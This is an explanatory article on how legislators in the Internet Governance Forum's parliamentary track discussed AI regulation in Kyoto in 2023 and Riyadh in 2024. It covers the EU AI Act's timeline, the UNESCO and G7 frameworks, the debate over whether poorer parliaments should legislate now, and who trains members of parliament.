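# AI governance in the parliamentary track of the Internet Governance Forum, 2023–2025

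## What the parliamentary track is and which AI rules it discussed

The Internet Governance Forum (IGF) is a yearly United Nations meeting where governments, companies, engineers and civil society discuss internet policy. It makes no binding decisions. Members of parliament have held their own sessions there since 2019, and these grew into the forum's parliamentary track, which ends each year with a joint text called the output document. Artificial intelligence first had its own session in the track in 2021. It took up a good part of the discussion in Kyoto in October 2023, Riyadh in December 2024 and Lillestrøm, just outside Oslo, in June 2025.

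### A forum without power to decide

The IGF came out of the World Summit on the Information Society, a UN summit held in Geneva in 2003 and Tunis in 2005. Governments argued over who should control the internet's central functions, above all the domain name system, and did not settle the matter. In their closing text, the Tunis Agenda of November 2005, they asked the UN Secretary-General to convene a forum for "multi-stakeholder policy dialogue", meaning discussion among governments, companies, technical experts and civil society.

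Paragraph 72 of that text, reproduced in IP Justice's *The Mandate of the IGF*, lists the forum's tasks. The first are to discuss public policy, help separate international bodies talk to one another and keep in touch with intergovernmental organisations. Under paragraph 77, which CircleID quoted, the forum has no oversight function, does not replace existing institutions and stays out of the internet's technical operation. It is to be a "neutral, non-duplicative and non-binding process".

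BTW Media's *The Tunis Agenda's Paragraph 72 and the forum that could not decide* argues that the IGF was meant from the start to have no decision-making power. The drafters kept the open forum separate from proposals for a global oversight body, partly to protect the powers of existing institutions and partly to keep the forum open. That seems right. Activists and company lobbyists can speak alongside ministers because nothing said in the room commits a government. The drawback, for anyone who wants an AI treaty, is that the IGF cannot negotiate one.

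The forum first met in autumn 2006. A small secretariat runs it under the UN Department of Economic and Social Affairs (UN DESA), and an advisory group appointed by the Secretary-General draws up the programme. According to IGF (2025), the General Assembly renewed the forum's mandate for ten years in December 2015, so its future was under review when the parliamentarians met in Lillestrøm.

### From a Berlin roundtable to a yearly track

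The German parliament started the parliamentary track. For the 2019 meeting in Berlin, it invited other parliaments directly, and members from poorer countries received travel funding. Digital Watch's *IGF 2019 Final Report* (2022) counted almost 150 members of parliament from 56 countries. Their message, the IGF's *Jimmy Schulz Call* (2019), is named after the Bundestag member who began the effort and died four days before the message was dated. The parliamentarians did not mention AI in it. They recommended that national parliaments exchange practices on internet policy and hear from companies, engineers and civil society before legislating. They also wanted an informal parliamentary group at the IGF.

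The Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU) co-organised the next roundtable, which took place in November 2020, online because of the pandemic (IGF, 2020). The IPU, founded in 1889, is the world organisation of national parliaments. Most parliaments belong to it, though the United States Congress does not. It brings members together, collects examples of legislation and passes resolutions, but it cannot legislate.

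The roundtable became a track in 2021, in Katowice. IGF (2021) lists UN DESA, the IPU and the Sejm (the lower house of the Polish parliament) as joint organisers. Members of parliament attended online preparatory sessions in the autumn, then three sessions and a roundtable in December. One of the three December sessions, held almost a year before ChatGPT appeared, was about what aspects of AI need regulating and how. According to the IGF's *Output document from the Parliamentary Track* (2021), parliaments should first establish what they want to regulate and why, check whether existing laws already cover AI systems, and keep any new rules flexible.

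AI nearly disappeared from the track again in 2022, when members met in Addis Ababa to discuss cyberthreats. The IGF's *Output document from the Parliamentary Track* (2022) mentions it once, as a possible tool against cybercrime that would need human rights safeguards. The members also asked the IGF to make the track more permanent. Regional sessions followed in 2023, with African and European members meeting in Tampere in June, members from Asia and the Pacific in Brisbane in August, and African members in Abuja in September (IGF, 2023). The track then met in Kyoto in October to discuss data, AI and disinformation.

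The organisers have stayed much the same. UN DESA and the IPU convene the track, the IGF Secretariat does most of the preparation, and the host country's parliament usually joins them. Ethiopia's House of Peoples' Representatives did so in 2022, Saudi Arabia's Shura Council worked with the organisers in 2024, and the Norwegian Storting was a partner in 2025. The Kyoto text lists no host parliament as co-organiser.

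### How an output document comes about

The forum's captioned transcripts of the closing sessions in Riyadh and Lillestrøm suggest that members did not draft and adopt the recent output documents, even though each document opens with the words "We, parliamentarians taking part in the Parliamentary Track".

Staff take notes on the members' discussions. Two officials, Andy Richardson of the IPU and Celine Bal of the IGF Secretariat, then work with colleagues to draft a text that will go out in the members' name. In Riyadh, according to the IGF's *Closing remarks and key messages from the Parliamentary Track* (2024), they circulated the draft on the afternoon of the closing session, drawing on discussions from the day before and that morning. In Lillestrøm, members received the draft on the morning of the last day. This left them little time to read it. In 2020, the organisers had left the draft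 open for comment for a week after the roundtable.

Comments on the text come by email and from the floor. In Riyadh, a member from Argentina asked for more on cybersecurity, disinformation and the environmental footprint of digital technology, and another participant asked for a reference to an IPU charter on science and technology. The staff took notes and promised to consider the suggestions. Richardson said the finished text would go to the forum's closing plenary two days later. The track held its public roundtable the day after these comments from the floor.

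Neither transcript records a vote. The staff judge what the room agrees on. The IGF's *Closing remarks and key messages from the Parliamentary Track* (2025) shows this most clearly. Richardson said that feedback on the draft pointed to a strong consensus, and he proposed accepting several additions, including one on environmental impact. Some members had also asked to delete references to civil society, the IGF and participation in international processes. Richardson declined because the deletions did not match the majority view in the discussions, and he offered anyone who disagreed the chance to explain. A member from Algeria then entered three reservations on behalf of a parliamentary assembly, arguing that each country should regulate the digital space according to its own society and culture. Richardson confirmed that the written version had arrived and moved on to the next speaker.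 At the end, he said the staff would "clean up" the document and circulate it.

The published text becomes part of the forum's record and goes to all national parliaments. IGF's *Shaping Digital Trust for the Internet We Want* (2023), the concept note for Kyoto, promised a "formal, action-oriented output", but "formal" means only that the text is the track's official result. The IGF described the 2021 document more exactly as "not being a negotiated document". The published texts do not bind parliaments or even the members who were in the room, and nobody has to report on what they did with them. One participant in Lillestrøm asked whether the organisers could review progress after six months. Richardson replied that everyone present was responsible, first of all the members in their own parliaments.

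An output document is therefore best read as a staff summary of what a self-selected group of legislators said, in wording that few of them strongly objected to. It is good evidence of what they were thinking about, but much weaker evidence that any particular parliament wants any particular rule.

### The rules that legislators compared

Five sets of rules come up repeatedly in the track's speeches and texts. Of these, only the European Union's AI Act is binding law.

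**The EU AI Act** sorts uses of AI by risk. It bans a few practices, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour. The next tier is "high-risk" uses. National Law Review (2026) gives as examples employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, along with AI inside products such as medical devices. Companies that supply high-risk systems must manage risks, keep documentation and make human oversight possible. Lighter transparency rules require that people know when they are talking to a machine and that synthetic images, audio and text carry a machine-readable mark. Most other uses face few new obligations.

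Separate duties apply to general-purpose models, the large models that underlie chatbots and many other products. Their developers must document them, publish a summary of the training data and have a copyright policy. Developers of the most capable models must also test for serious risks, reduce them and report serious incidents. Legislators added these duties during negotiations on the European Commission's proposal of April 2021, which had contained none of them.

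The Act binds companies and public bodies more than it binds states. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026), it covers providers, deployers, importers and distributors anywhere in the world if they place AI on the EU market. This is one reason legislators in Accra or Kathmandu have to take an interest in it.

The EU AI Act was at a different stage each time members discussed it at the three meetings. In Kyoto it was still a draft under negotiation. By Riyadh it had been in force since 1 August 2024, but none of its duties applied yet. Its bans took effect in February 2025, four months before Lillestrøm, and its duties for general-purpose models in August 2025, soon after that meeting. The high-risk rules were due to follow in August 2026.

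They did not. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a set of amendments, the AI Omnibus. The European Parliament approved it on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The delay was meant to give industry time to put the necessary technical standards in place, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The amending law has been in force since 27 July 2026, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports. The dates now stand as follows:

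| Part of the AI Act | Earlier date | Date as of late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses such as hiring, education and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Marking of synthetic content, for systems already on the market before August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on AI that makes intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material | none | 2 December 2026 |

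The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) gives the dates for regulated products and for marking synthetic content. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian communications regulator AKOS, describes the new ban. The amendment added that ban but extended other deadlines. The part of the Act with the most detailed obligations, which legislators elsewhere had been studying since 2021, does not yet apply.

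**The UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of AI** dates from November 2021. It sets out values, principles and policy proposals for governments, including that states should not use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance. It is addressed to UNESCO's member states but does not bind them. Latifa Al-Abdulkarim, a member of the Saudi Shura Council who had sat on the expert group behind the text, spoke at the Kyoto roundtable about how it was written (IGF transcript, *The Role of Parliamentarians in Shaping a Trusted Internet Empowering All People*, 2023). She said about two dozen people from different regions had argued over which principles to include and even over the difference between a principle and a value. All 193 member states adopted the result, she said, and each could now select what suited its own laws and culture. That freedom helps explain the wide support, but it also makes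 adoption a poor guide to what a given country will do.

**The Hiroshima AI Process** is an initiative of the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies. Japan launched it in May 2023, during its presidency of the group. Tomoko Ukishima, who chaired the committee responsible for telecommunications in Japan's House of Representatives, presented it in Kyoto as unfinished, with guiding principles due by the end of the year. The G7 published principles and a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI on 30 October 2023, less than three weeks after the forum closed. Under the code, developers test their systems before and after release, disclose what the systems can and cannot do, and work on ways to label AI-made content. The code is voluntary for both companies and governments. Since February 2025, companies have been able to report publicly on how they follow it, through the OECD, an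 organisation of mostly wealthy countries.

**The African Union Data Policy Framework**, which the Union endorsed in 2022, covers AI only indirectly. It advises African governments on how to protect data, share it across borders and bring their national rules closer together. It is not binding, unlike the Union's Malabo Convention on cybersecurity and personal data, a treaty that binds the states that ratify it. The framework came up in debates on AI because AI systems need data and because the Union had no continental AI strategy until 2024. Sam George, a member of Ghana's parliament, gave another reason in Kyoto. George said that Europe deals with technology companies as a bloc, and that African states would need a collective position on data to get the same companies to negotiate. The IGF's *Output document from the Parliamentary Track* (2023) mentions the framework and the EU AI Act in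 a single clause, although the framework is only advisory and the Act was about to become enforceable law.

**The Global Digital Compact** is an agreement among UN member states on digital cooperation, from internet access to data and AI. When the forum met in Kyoto, the Compact existed only as a policy brief by the Secretary-General. IISD's *Internet Governance Forum Pivots to Global Digital Compact* (2023) reported that the forum's results, including those of the parliamentary track, would provide a framework for it. This probably overstates the track's role, since governments negotiated the text among themselves in New York. They adopted it in September 2024, three months before the forum met in Riyadh. The Compact is a political commitment and creates no legal duties for governments or companies. On AI, governments promised an international scientific panel and a regular global dialogue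 on governance, and the General Assembly set up both in August 2025.

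## Kyoto, October 2023: whether and how to legislate on AI

The parliamentary track in Kyoto consisted of four ninety-minute sessions over two days. In the IGF's concept note, the organisers scheduled data governance for late morning on Sunday 8 October and AI for straight after lunch. A public roundtable in the plenary hall followed on Monday afternoon, then a session on disinformation. More than 70 members of parliament from 38 countries attended, some online, according to the Internet Governance Forum's *IGF 2023 Summary* (2023). Members of the European Parliament and of the Pan-African Parliament, the African Union's assembly, also attended. About twice as many parliamentarians had taken part in Berlin in 2019.

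Only one of the AI session's five panellists was a legislator, Cedric Frolick, who oversaw the committees of South Africa's National Assembly. Three came from companies. James Hairston ran international policy at OpenAI, Nicola Morini Bianzino was chief technology officer of the consultancy EY, and Genie Sugene Gan handled government affairs for the cybersecurity firm Kaspersky. The fifth, Eliamani Laltaika, was a judge of the High Court of Tanzania. Prateek Sibal of UNESCO moderated.

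Legislators made up for this by speaking from the floor. *Facilitating trustworthy innovation* (2023), the Internet Governance Forum's captioned transcript, shows that Sibal asked for three brief questions but seven people gave speeches, and five more did so towards the end. At least seven of the twelve speakers came from African countries. This shaped the discussion, which was more about whether a parliament with few experts should legislate at all than about whether AI might escape human control.

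### Whether to legislate now

Laltaika, a judge, wanted parliaments to start legislating at once. He said legislators did not need to understand all of AI. They could pick a few problems that affected their people, pass a law, and change it if it turned out badly. He argued for speed because when parliament has passed no law, a court has to find its own reasoning and may look anywhere in the world for it. He asked the members why they gave judges so much leeway.

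Laltaika also had a diplomatic reason for wanting a national law or policy on AI. International bodies were working on common rules, and a country with neither would have little to say when others proposed theirs. He quoted a Maasai saying about never going to a community meeting without your own position.

Several members were more hesitant. One from Cameroon asked whether legislators were regulating for the benefits or out of fear, since people tend to block what they do not know. The chair of the ICT committee in Nigeria's National Assembly recalled similar alarm over cloud computing, which people later learned to live with. "Let's not legislate to kill AI," he said. He preferred to pass laws that accommodate the technology within clear limits, and fix problems as they appeared.

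Laltaika answered that a law can permit or encourage something as well as prohibit it. For example, a statute could require AI investors to train local engineers. His position was close to the Nigerian chair's, since both wanted to introduce light rules soon and correct them later.

The members who accepted the need for a law disagreed about its form. Laltaika suggested either adding sections on AI to existing laws on education, data protection, copyright and cybercrime, or writing a single AI act. A Gambian member described something like the first option, saying that Gambia's parliament had widened the definition of computer systems in its 2009 communications act while a cybercrime bill was still pending. Sarah Opendi, a member from Uganda, preferred a separate act because AI affects so many sectors.

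Laltaika's argument is weak because parliaments correct themselves slowly. At Monday's roundtable the moderator, Swiss ambassador Thomas Schneider, said that a law in Switzerland normally takes about five years, and another five if voters reject it in a referendum. Latifa Al-Abdulkarim, a member of Saudi Arabia's Shura Council, said her country's data protection law had taken almost ten. According to the IGF's transcript, she proposed that parliaments begin drafting immediately, because they cannot know when they will need the law, while regulators run sandboxes, which are supervised trials of new technology. Legislators would then use the results in the draft.

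Sumana Shrestha, a member of Nepal's parliament, mentioned faster tools. Nepal's government can issue a law that stays in force for 60 days while parliament prepares a replacement, or it can ban something outright, as it did with cryptocurrency, which she said officials had not understood. The member from Cameroon was worried about this kind of reaction.

Brando Benifei, who was helping to steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, thought preparation before legislating was worth the time. A special committee of the Parliament had studied AI for more than a year, hearing from academics, companies and international organisations, before work on the legislation began. Without such preparation, he said, parliaments make wrong decisions and have to correct them. Laltaika accepted that such corrections would be needed, whereas Benifei wanted to avoid them. But the European Parliament had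 the staff and money for a year of hearings, and many of the other parliaments represented in Kyoto did not. For them, a few amendments like the Gambia's look more realistic than a special committee or a comprehensive act.

### Regulating uses or regulating technology

A senator from Mexico compared AI to a gun, saying that a hunter may own one but faces consequences if he kills someone with it. Mexican law already covered offences committed over the internet, so he saw no reason to regulate the tool and thought doing so would only stifle creativity. The comparison does not quite support him, because many countries also restrict who may own a gun, and which kinds, before anyone misuses one.

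Another Mexican senator, who chaired an equality commission, said online abuse had driven people to suicide. She wanted platforms to commit to not normalising attacks on women's dignity. She added that Mexico already had rules on digital violence against women and was ahead of the EU on this.

Speakers took up the argument again at the roundtable. Vint Cerf, chair of the IGF's Leadership Panel and one of the engineers who designed the internet's basic protocols, called the current fascination with large language models, the systems behind chatbots, "in some sense a distraction". He urged legislators to concentrate on outcomes by asking how people use such systems and what harm results. Benifei agreed, saying that rules about uses last longer than rules about a particular technology and that regulating the technology itself should be the exception.

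Bianzino told the members on Sunday that AI is many technologies, and that a rule that suits one may make no sense for another. A fingerprint or a face scan is stored data about a person, but he argued that a language model does not store what it learns in that way, so rules written to protect data do not suit it. He said legislators should decide what actions they want such systems to be able to take, and compared relying on data rules to applying road regulations to aeroplanes.

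To support this, Bianzino challenged members to put their own data into a model's training and then try to find it. He called that "mission impossible" and put the chance of seeing your social security number at perhaps one in a billion. This was too confident. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues had already shown that OpenAI's GPT-2 could reproduce hundreds of passages from its training text word for word, some containing names, phone numbers and email addresses. The odds for any one person may be low, but a model can still reveal personal data that data protection law is meant to protect.

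Hairston said that OpenAI tried to stop its products from giving out personal information, but that people could find workarounds and the company wanted to hear about them.

Hairston expected countries to regulate AI sector by sector and to reach different answers for law, health and finance. OpenAI had put most of its effort into the riskiest and most capable systems, and had helped set up the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body concerned with the safety of the most advanced models. When Sibal asked which specific regulation OpenAI was calling for, Hairston named none and referred the audience to the company's system cards, such as the one for GPT-4, which are reports on the harms OpenAI tests for. These reports are useful to legislators, but OpenAI decides what they include.

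Gan wanted rules based on a society's values, because values change more slowly than products. She cited Japan, which had principles for human-centred AI and several separate laws, including one that requires large online shops to disclose how they rank search results. She also asked for incentives for developers and particular attention to AI used in high-stakes decisions.

Frolick thought legislators could regulate the technology itself. He said there were tools he would not want anyone to develop or deploy in South Africa, such as advanced military technology in the wrong hands. Bianzino had doubted whether politicians know what people want from AI regulation. Frolick replied that people vote for their representatives, who therefore have a mandate to make rules.

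In practice these positions overlap. Bianzino's "actions" are close to Benifei's uses, and even the senator who used the gun analogy accepted that one "can regulate certain things". General-purpose models are the hard case because their developers cannot know everything customers will do with them. A rule about uses therefore applies to the customer and may never apply to the developer. Hairston's concern about the most capable systems was about the technology itself, whatever people used it for. The EU eventually included both duties tied to uses and duties tied to the technology in the AI Act. In Kyoto nobody asked Cerf or Benifei how a focus on outcomes would deal with general-purpose models, though Benifei's "exception" left room for them.

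### Why other countries cannot simply copy Europe

A speaker from Italy proposed that the rest of the world adopt something similar to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Europe's existing law on personal data. He conceded that many people saw Europe as a leader in regulation and not in innovation, but thought the protection of human rights was worth it. Bianzino warned that tight rules would send start-ups to London, the United States or India, though he was not sure that Britain's lighter approach was right either.

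A strong answer to the Italian proposal had come that morning, in the session on data. Alison Gillwald, who heads the think tank Research ICT Africa, said that many countries had copied the GDPR without the laws on access to information that balance it in Europe. She added that such complex laws depend on working institutions, which many countries lack (Internet Governance Forum, *Governing Data*, 2023). Tobias Bacherle, a Green member of the German Bundestag, admitted at the same session that Europe's own cookie rules had left people clicking through consent notices on every website without really knowing what they agreed to.

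Gillwald preferred the African Union's Data Policy Framework because it lets governments build the necessary conditions step by step, from broadband to regulators. It also comes with a self-assessment tool and support for putting it into practice. But she said very few African parliamentarians, even in governing parties, had heard of the framework about six months after its adoption.

Shrestha described the same difficulty in Nepal. She doubted that her country could monitor or regulate very large technology companies. Many educated people emigrate, so good policies are not carried out and there is nobody to staff a regulator. She therefore wanted minimum standards, above all for protecting children, that would apply everywhere but that each country could adapt. She also asked richer countries to share tools such as software for detecting deepfakes. She thought even a simple pop-up telling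 people not to believe everything they see online would help.

Companies would follow the minimum standards Shrestha proposed only if somebody with market power enforced them, and the IGF cannot do so. In effect, she was hoping that standards set by larger markets would protect people in smaller ones.

Al-Abdulkarim thought countries could do a lot with existing principles. Saudi Arabia had selected some from the UNESCO Recommendation and put one body in charge of overseeing how other government entities applied them. Those entities received incentives to apply the principles. A state with little leverage over foreign companies could do the same, but what she described covered only the government's own use of AI.

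She also wanted regulators "in the loop" while companies develop their systems, so that rules reflect practice. Benifei agreed that legislators need to stay close to developers. But he warned that companies have vested interests and far more power than some of the parliaments they talk to, so legislators have to stay independent enough to decide for themselves.

### African data and small languages

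A member from Ghana asked Hairston how an AI tool for agriculture trained on data about a farmer in Texas could help a farmer in Ghana. He also asked how OpenAI was working with African data providers.

Hairston admitted that OpenAI had trained its models largely on the English-language part of the web and that they performed worse in less widely spoken languages and dialects. He said this "needs to change, full stop", and cited the company's pilot project with the government of Iceland, whose language has few speakers and little text online. He invited other governments to test the models and report where they failed, and said OpenAI wanted more partnerships to obtain good language data.

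He did not name an African partner, but Sibal told him about one candidate, Masakhane, a community of researchers who build datasets in African languages. Sibal distinguished between listening to such people and giving them resources. Iceland is also an awkward precedent because it is a rich country with one main language to support, while many African governments have dozens of languages and much less money.

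Bianzino compared AI to the internet, which does not discriminate between languages and depends on what people put into it. But more text from people already online will not fill the gap left by those who are offline. Gillwald had said in the data session that most African countries had less than half their population online, and that people without access were invisible to algorithms.

When Judge Laltaika said something in Swahili during the session, the live translation failed. Sibal pointed this out, and Laltaika replied that he wanted AI to understand everything, including Maasai.

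### The missing US legislators

Sam George of Ghana complained to the roundtable that he had not seen a single member of the US Congress at an IGF session since the parliamentary meetings began in 2019, even though Congress makes the law for many of the platforms that Africans use. He mentioned the CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law that lets American authorities order US companies to hand over data even if they store it abroad. In his view, the law put African users at risk, and its drafters had not considered African values or interests.

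Others had said similar things the day before. A member from Iran noted that American representatives could question the head of TikTok and European regulators could fine technology companies, but few other governments could do either. A speaker from Liberia wanted African parliaments to be able to summon the companies as the US Congress had. Bacherle said that Europeans also considered the CLOUD Act a problem because it conflicted with the GDPR. The EU had at least been able to negotiate a data agreement with the United States.

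According to the IGF's transcript, Schneider told George to raise the matter with the organisers, and closed the session by saying he hoped members of Congress would come next time. The way the organisers sent invitations may partly explain their absence. The IGF's page for the track includes a letter to the presidents of national groups in the IPU, but Congress is not a member, so the letter had no obvious recipient in Washington. Still, an invitation to Congress would not have given Ghana any say over American law. The collective African position that George also called for would do more to strengthen the continent's bargaining power.

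### The output document of 12 October

The first of the published text's nine paragraphs is about legislation in general. It says that laws for the digital space should preserve human dignity, comply with human rights obligations, be proportionate, and protect people from harmful uses of technology. It also says that these laws should focus on outcomes "rather than on specific technologies", and that women, young people and marginalised groups should help make them.

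Under paragraph 3, legislation must be interoperable across borders to be effective, meaning that national laws should work together but need not be identical. A member who wants the GDPR everywhere can accept this term, and so can one who wants each country to choose its own principles. The paragraph lists the African Union's framework and the EU's AI Act as examples of instruments that can further cooperation.

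Paragraph 5, which deals only with AI, says that AI governance should be "agile", with transparency, reliability, safety and human control in both design and use. Design concerns the technology itself, so this is slightly at odds with the preference for outcomes in paragraph 1. Four points follow, on local data, sandboxes, training for parliamentarians and the role of the IPU.

Much of this matches what people had said in the sessions:

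| Point in the output document | Who raised it in Kyoto |
|---|---|
| Outcomes over specific technologies (paragraph 1) | Cerf, then Benifei |
| The African Union's data framework (paragraph 3) | Gillwald and George |
| More control and transparency for users over their data (paragraph 4) | Bacherle |
| AI based on good local data (paragraph 5) | The member from Ghana; Gan also noted the Western bias of datasets |
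| Sandboxes (paragraph 5) | Al-Abdulkarim, and Laura Tresca of the Brazilian Internet Steering Committee |
| Training for parliamentarians (paragraph 5) | George and others in the data session |
| IPU support for dialogue on AI (paragraph 5) | Al-Abdulkarim, who asked the IPU to provide access to resources on AI governance |

Similar wording does not prove authorship, and Cerf, Gillwald, Gan and Tresca were not legislators. Gillwald had said that the African framework provides "a very enabling environment for more positive use of data", and paragraph 4 of the IGF's document has almost the same phrase. The drafters most likely worked from notes of her session, but they and Gillwald may both have drawn on the same policy literature. The term "agile governance" did not originate in the discussion, since the organisers had used it in their concept note before the forum opened.

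The drafters also changed some ideas. Tresca had proposed an international sandbox for testing data-driven products, because data crosses borders. In paragraph 5, the sandboxes are for developing and testing AI legislation, which is closer to Al-Abdulkarim's plan and drops the international element. George had complained in the data session that he was hearing a lot about sandboxes and little about what parliamentarians could do, and the new wording gives them some role.

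The members' text omits several disputes. In paragraph 1, they agree that there should be strong legislation, but do not say whether to pass it now, as Laltaika wanted, or after long study. They do not mention the most capable models, the absence of US legislators, the CLOUD Act, or a Namibian member's remark that people were already losing jobs because nobody had trained them to work with AI. They warn that AI could widen digital divides and ask for "greater democratization and localization", but do not say who should collect local data or pay for it. Only one of the four points on AI is addressed to a particular organisation, the IPU, which they ask to support a global dialogue among parliaments on how to govern AI.

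## Riyadh, December 2024: a call for an international AI framework and better-equipped parliaments

According to the *IGF 2024 Annual Meeting Summary Report* (2024), over 90 parliamentarians from more than 35 countries took part in the Riyadh track on site or online, along with members of the European and Pan-African Parliaments. The track had nine sessions, up from four in Kyoto. The IGF Secretariat had also worked with parliaments at regional forums in Uzbekistan, Senegal and Ethiopia that year, and with Argentina's Chamber of Deputies on an AI summit in Buenos Aires.

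On Monday 16 December, members heard from Doreen Bogdan-Martin, head of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's telecoms agency. They then discussed the UN's agreements on digital policy and the priorities of each region. On Tuesday they met companies that build large AI systems, talked about inclusive innovation and online harms, and questioned youth leaders. The day ended with a session on what parliaments need to make digital policy. On Wednesday, six members from six countries held a public roundtable.

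### Few AI bills to report

In the roundtable and Tuesday's last two sessions, members described many digital laws and plans but few about AI itself.

| Country | Law or plan that members described | Stage in December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | An AI bill, a national AI policy and a personal data protection act | Bill under debate, policy due in early 2025, data act nearly ready to pass |
| Egypt | An AI governance bill | One member was drafting it |
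| Saudi Arabia | Draft AI rules, on top of laws on personal data, cybercrime and telecommunications | Members had not decided whether to approve the AI drafts |
| Norway | An electronic communications act, a strategy against disinformation and EU digital laws | Act new, strategy in preparation |
| Namibia | An access to information act and a broadband policy | Act dates from 2022 |
| Armenia | A 1% tax for freelancers, and AI to detect risks in the tax system | Tax law recently adopted |

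Palwasha Mohammad Zai Khan, who chaired the Pakistani Senate's committee on information technology, wanted AI regulated because of fake news. In the transcript of the Internet Governance Forum's *Parliamentary Track Roundtable* (2024), she called Pakistanis an emotional nation who readily take to the streets and find out later that the news was fake. A bill that another senator had introduced that September would create a national commission to oversee AI. Fabricated news can start a riot, but a government can also cite that danger to justify suppressing protest, and Pakistan had been blocking X since February 2024.

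Pakistan's cabinet approved the policy in late July 2025, though Khan had expected it early that year. It is mainly a plan for training, funding and wider use of AI, so it is not a substitute for a law that could place duties on companies.

The Egyptian bill was at an earlier stage. Sahar Albazar told the dialogue with youth leaders that she was drafting it with the help of roundtables, to which she invited companies, experts, international organisations and civil society (Internet Governance Forum, *Leading the digital transformation journey*, 2024). She did not describe what the bill would require.

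A member of Saudi Arabia's Shura Council said his country already had nearly all the supporting rules, including ethical policies, but that members disagreed over the AI drafts and were trying to stay "in the middle" while they watched what happened. Unlike most of the parliaments at the forum, the council is appointed by the king, who also issues the laws.

Norway had less choice, since it adopts much of the EU's market law despite being outside the EU. Sigbjørn Gjelsvik, a member of the Norwegian parliament, said Norway would follow the EU's debates and adopt the new legislation. At the end of June 2025, the Norwegian government published a draft law to implement the AI Act.

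African countries had made some progress on data law. Franz von Weizsäcker of GIZ, the German government's development agency, said that 22 of the African Union's 55 members had asked for help adopting its Data Policy Framework. Nine had assessed how far along they were, and Angola, Zambia and the Gambia were among those drafting policy or law. In Kyoto, Alison Gillwald had complained that hardly any African parliamentarians had heard of the framework.

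### Whether to follow the EU

Late on Tuesday, Jamal Fakhro of Bahrain said he was in a dilemma, because companies had told members that morning that there was no need for regulation yet, and now a UNESCO official was explaining how to regulate. He asked whether it was time for a law like the one the EU had just adopted, or whether countries should rely on their existing data protection, privacy and consumer laws. His account of the morning may be a little unfair. Digital Watch's *Balancing innovation and oversight* (2024) describes a debate between adapting existing privacy law and writing new law for AI, and either option would regulate AI.

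Catherine Mumma, a senator from Kenya, wondered whether it was too early for an AI law, according to the transcript of the Internet Governance Forum's *Building parliamentary capacity to effectively shape the digital realm* (2024). She thought a badly informed law might stifle innovation, so she preferred to strengthen laws on particular harms, such as those that protect children from abuse.

This works well where someone uses AI to do something that is already a crime. It works less well when a bank's software unfairly turns down loan applicants, because that may not be a crime and the applicants may never learn why they were refused. The EU put credit assessment on its high-risk list for that kind of reason. A parliament that follows Mumma would have to check its banking, employment and health laws one at a time for such gaps.

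None of the four experts on the panel advised Fakhro to copy the EU. Von Weizsäcker said that Europe concentrates on risk, whereas the African debates he had followed focused more on growth and innovation. He still recommended tiers of risk, with rules for systems such as those that handle the biometric data of a whole population, because he did not want countries to "regulate all the innovators and startups to death". Risk tiers are central to the EU's AI Act, so he was recommending the Act's structure but applying it to fewer systems.

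Becky Burr, a board member of ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet domain names, compared the debate to the one over online privacy in the 1990s, when some countries waited and others addressed the harms directly. She thought parliaments should agree on principles, examine the riskiest uses carefully and leave the rest alone for now, since a law about a specific technology can be out of date by the day it is signed.

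Cedric Wachholz of UNESCO outlined a procedure for deciding whether and how to regulate AI. UNESCO's consultation paper on AI regulation, which drew on comments from more than 100 parliamentarians and experts, distinguishes nine approaches, ranging from broad principles and technical standards to risk tiers and liability for damage. He expected most countries to mix them. Before choosing, he said, a parliament should identify a public problem, a right that needs protection or a future it wants to bring about, then check that it has suitable legal tools and that a law is feasible politically, legally and administratively. If all these conditions are met, it should probably regulate.

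Wachholz also said that more than 30 parliaments had adopted AI regulation in the past year. He probably misspoke, because UNESCO's paper gives a similar number for the whole period since 2016 and counts any law that explicitly mentions AI.

Olga Skorokhodova of Google said the company had taken an active part in discussions of the AI Act and generally supported its risk-based approach. She said each country should decide whether to pass what she called hard regulation. The Saudi data and AI authority, which she had met that morning, did not want such regulation, she said, and was working on standards for certifying AI systems.

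### Who trains the legislators

Members agreed much more readily that they lacked knowledge. Mumma said that over 95% of parliamentarians did not understand the technical side. This was a guess, but nobody disputed it. She wanted training to extend beyond the technology committees, because she sat on the health committee and might have to shape a law on telemedicine.

Alhagie Mbow, a Gambian member who had worked in software for 25 years, considered himself one in a hundred or two. He blamed the knowledge gap for long delays, since members who do not understand a bill have to consult widely before they can vote on it. Maha Abdel Nasser of Egypt said she knew of many training programmes for governments but had never heard of one for parliaments. (Mbow had. He thanked ICANN for training almost 30 members in Rwanda that July.)

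UNESCO planned a standalone online course for parliamentarians for mid-2025, with six modules taking about twelve hours in total. Skorokhodova of Google said the company's charity had given $5 million to a programme that teaches public officials about AI in ten languages. Google had also run seven "AI Academies" in 2024 for policymakers in emerging markets, which she described as crash courses on using and regulating AI.

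Learning about AI regulation from Google is a problem for members because they may have to regulate the company. Parliaments with the smallest staffs have the fewest other sources of information. Brando Benifei had warned about this imbalance in Kyoto, and a Saudi member raised a similar concern when he asked technology companies to be more open with parliaments about their algorithms. Skorokhodova replied that the industry was disclosing more, but that full disclosure would give away commercial secrets. She also pointed out that YouTube users can turn off recommendations, which helps viewers without telling legislators how the system works.

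The training may still be good. A sensible parliament would accept technical training from any competent provider but seek advice on what the law should say from someone else. In their published text, the members ask parliaments, UN organisations and the IPU to put more into training, but do not discuss who should provide it.

### What the IPU had adopted

In Kyoto, members had asked the IPU to support a dialogue on AI. By the Riyadh meeting, the IPU had two texts on different subjects to show them.

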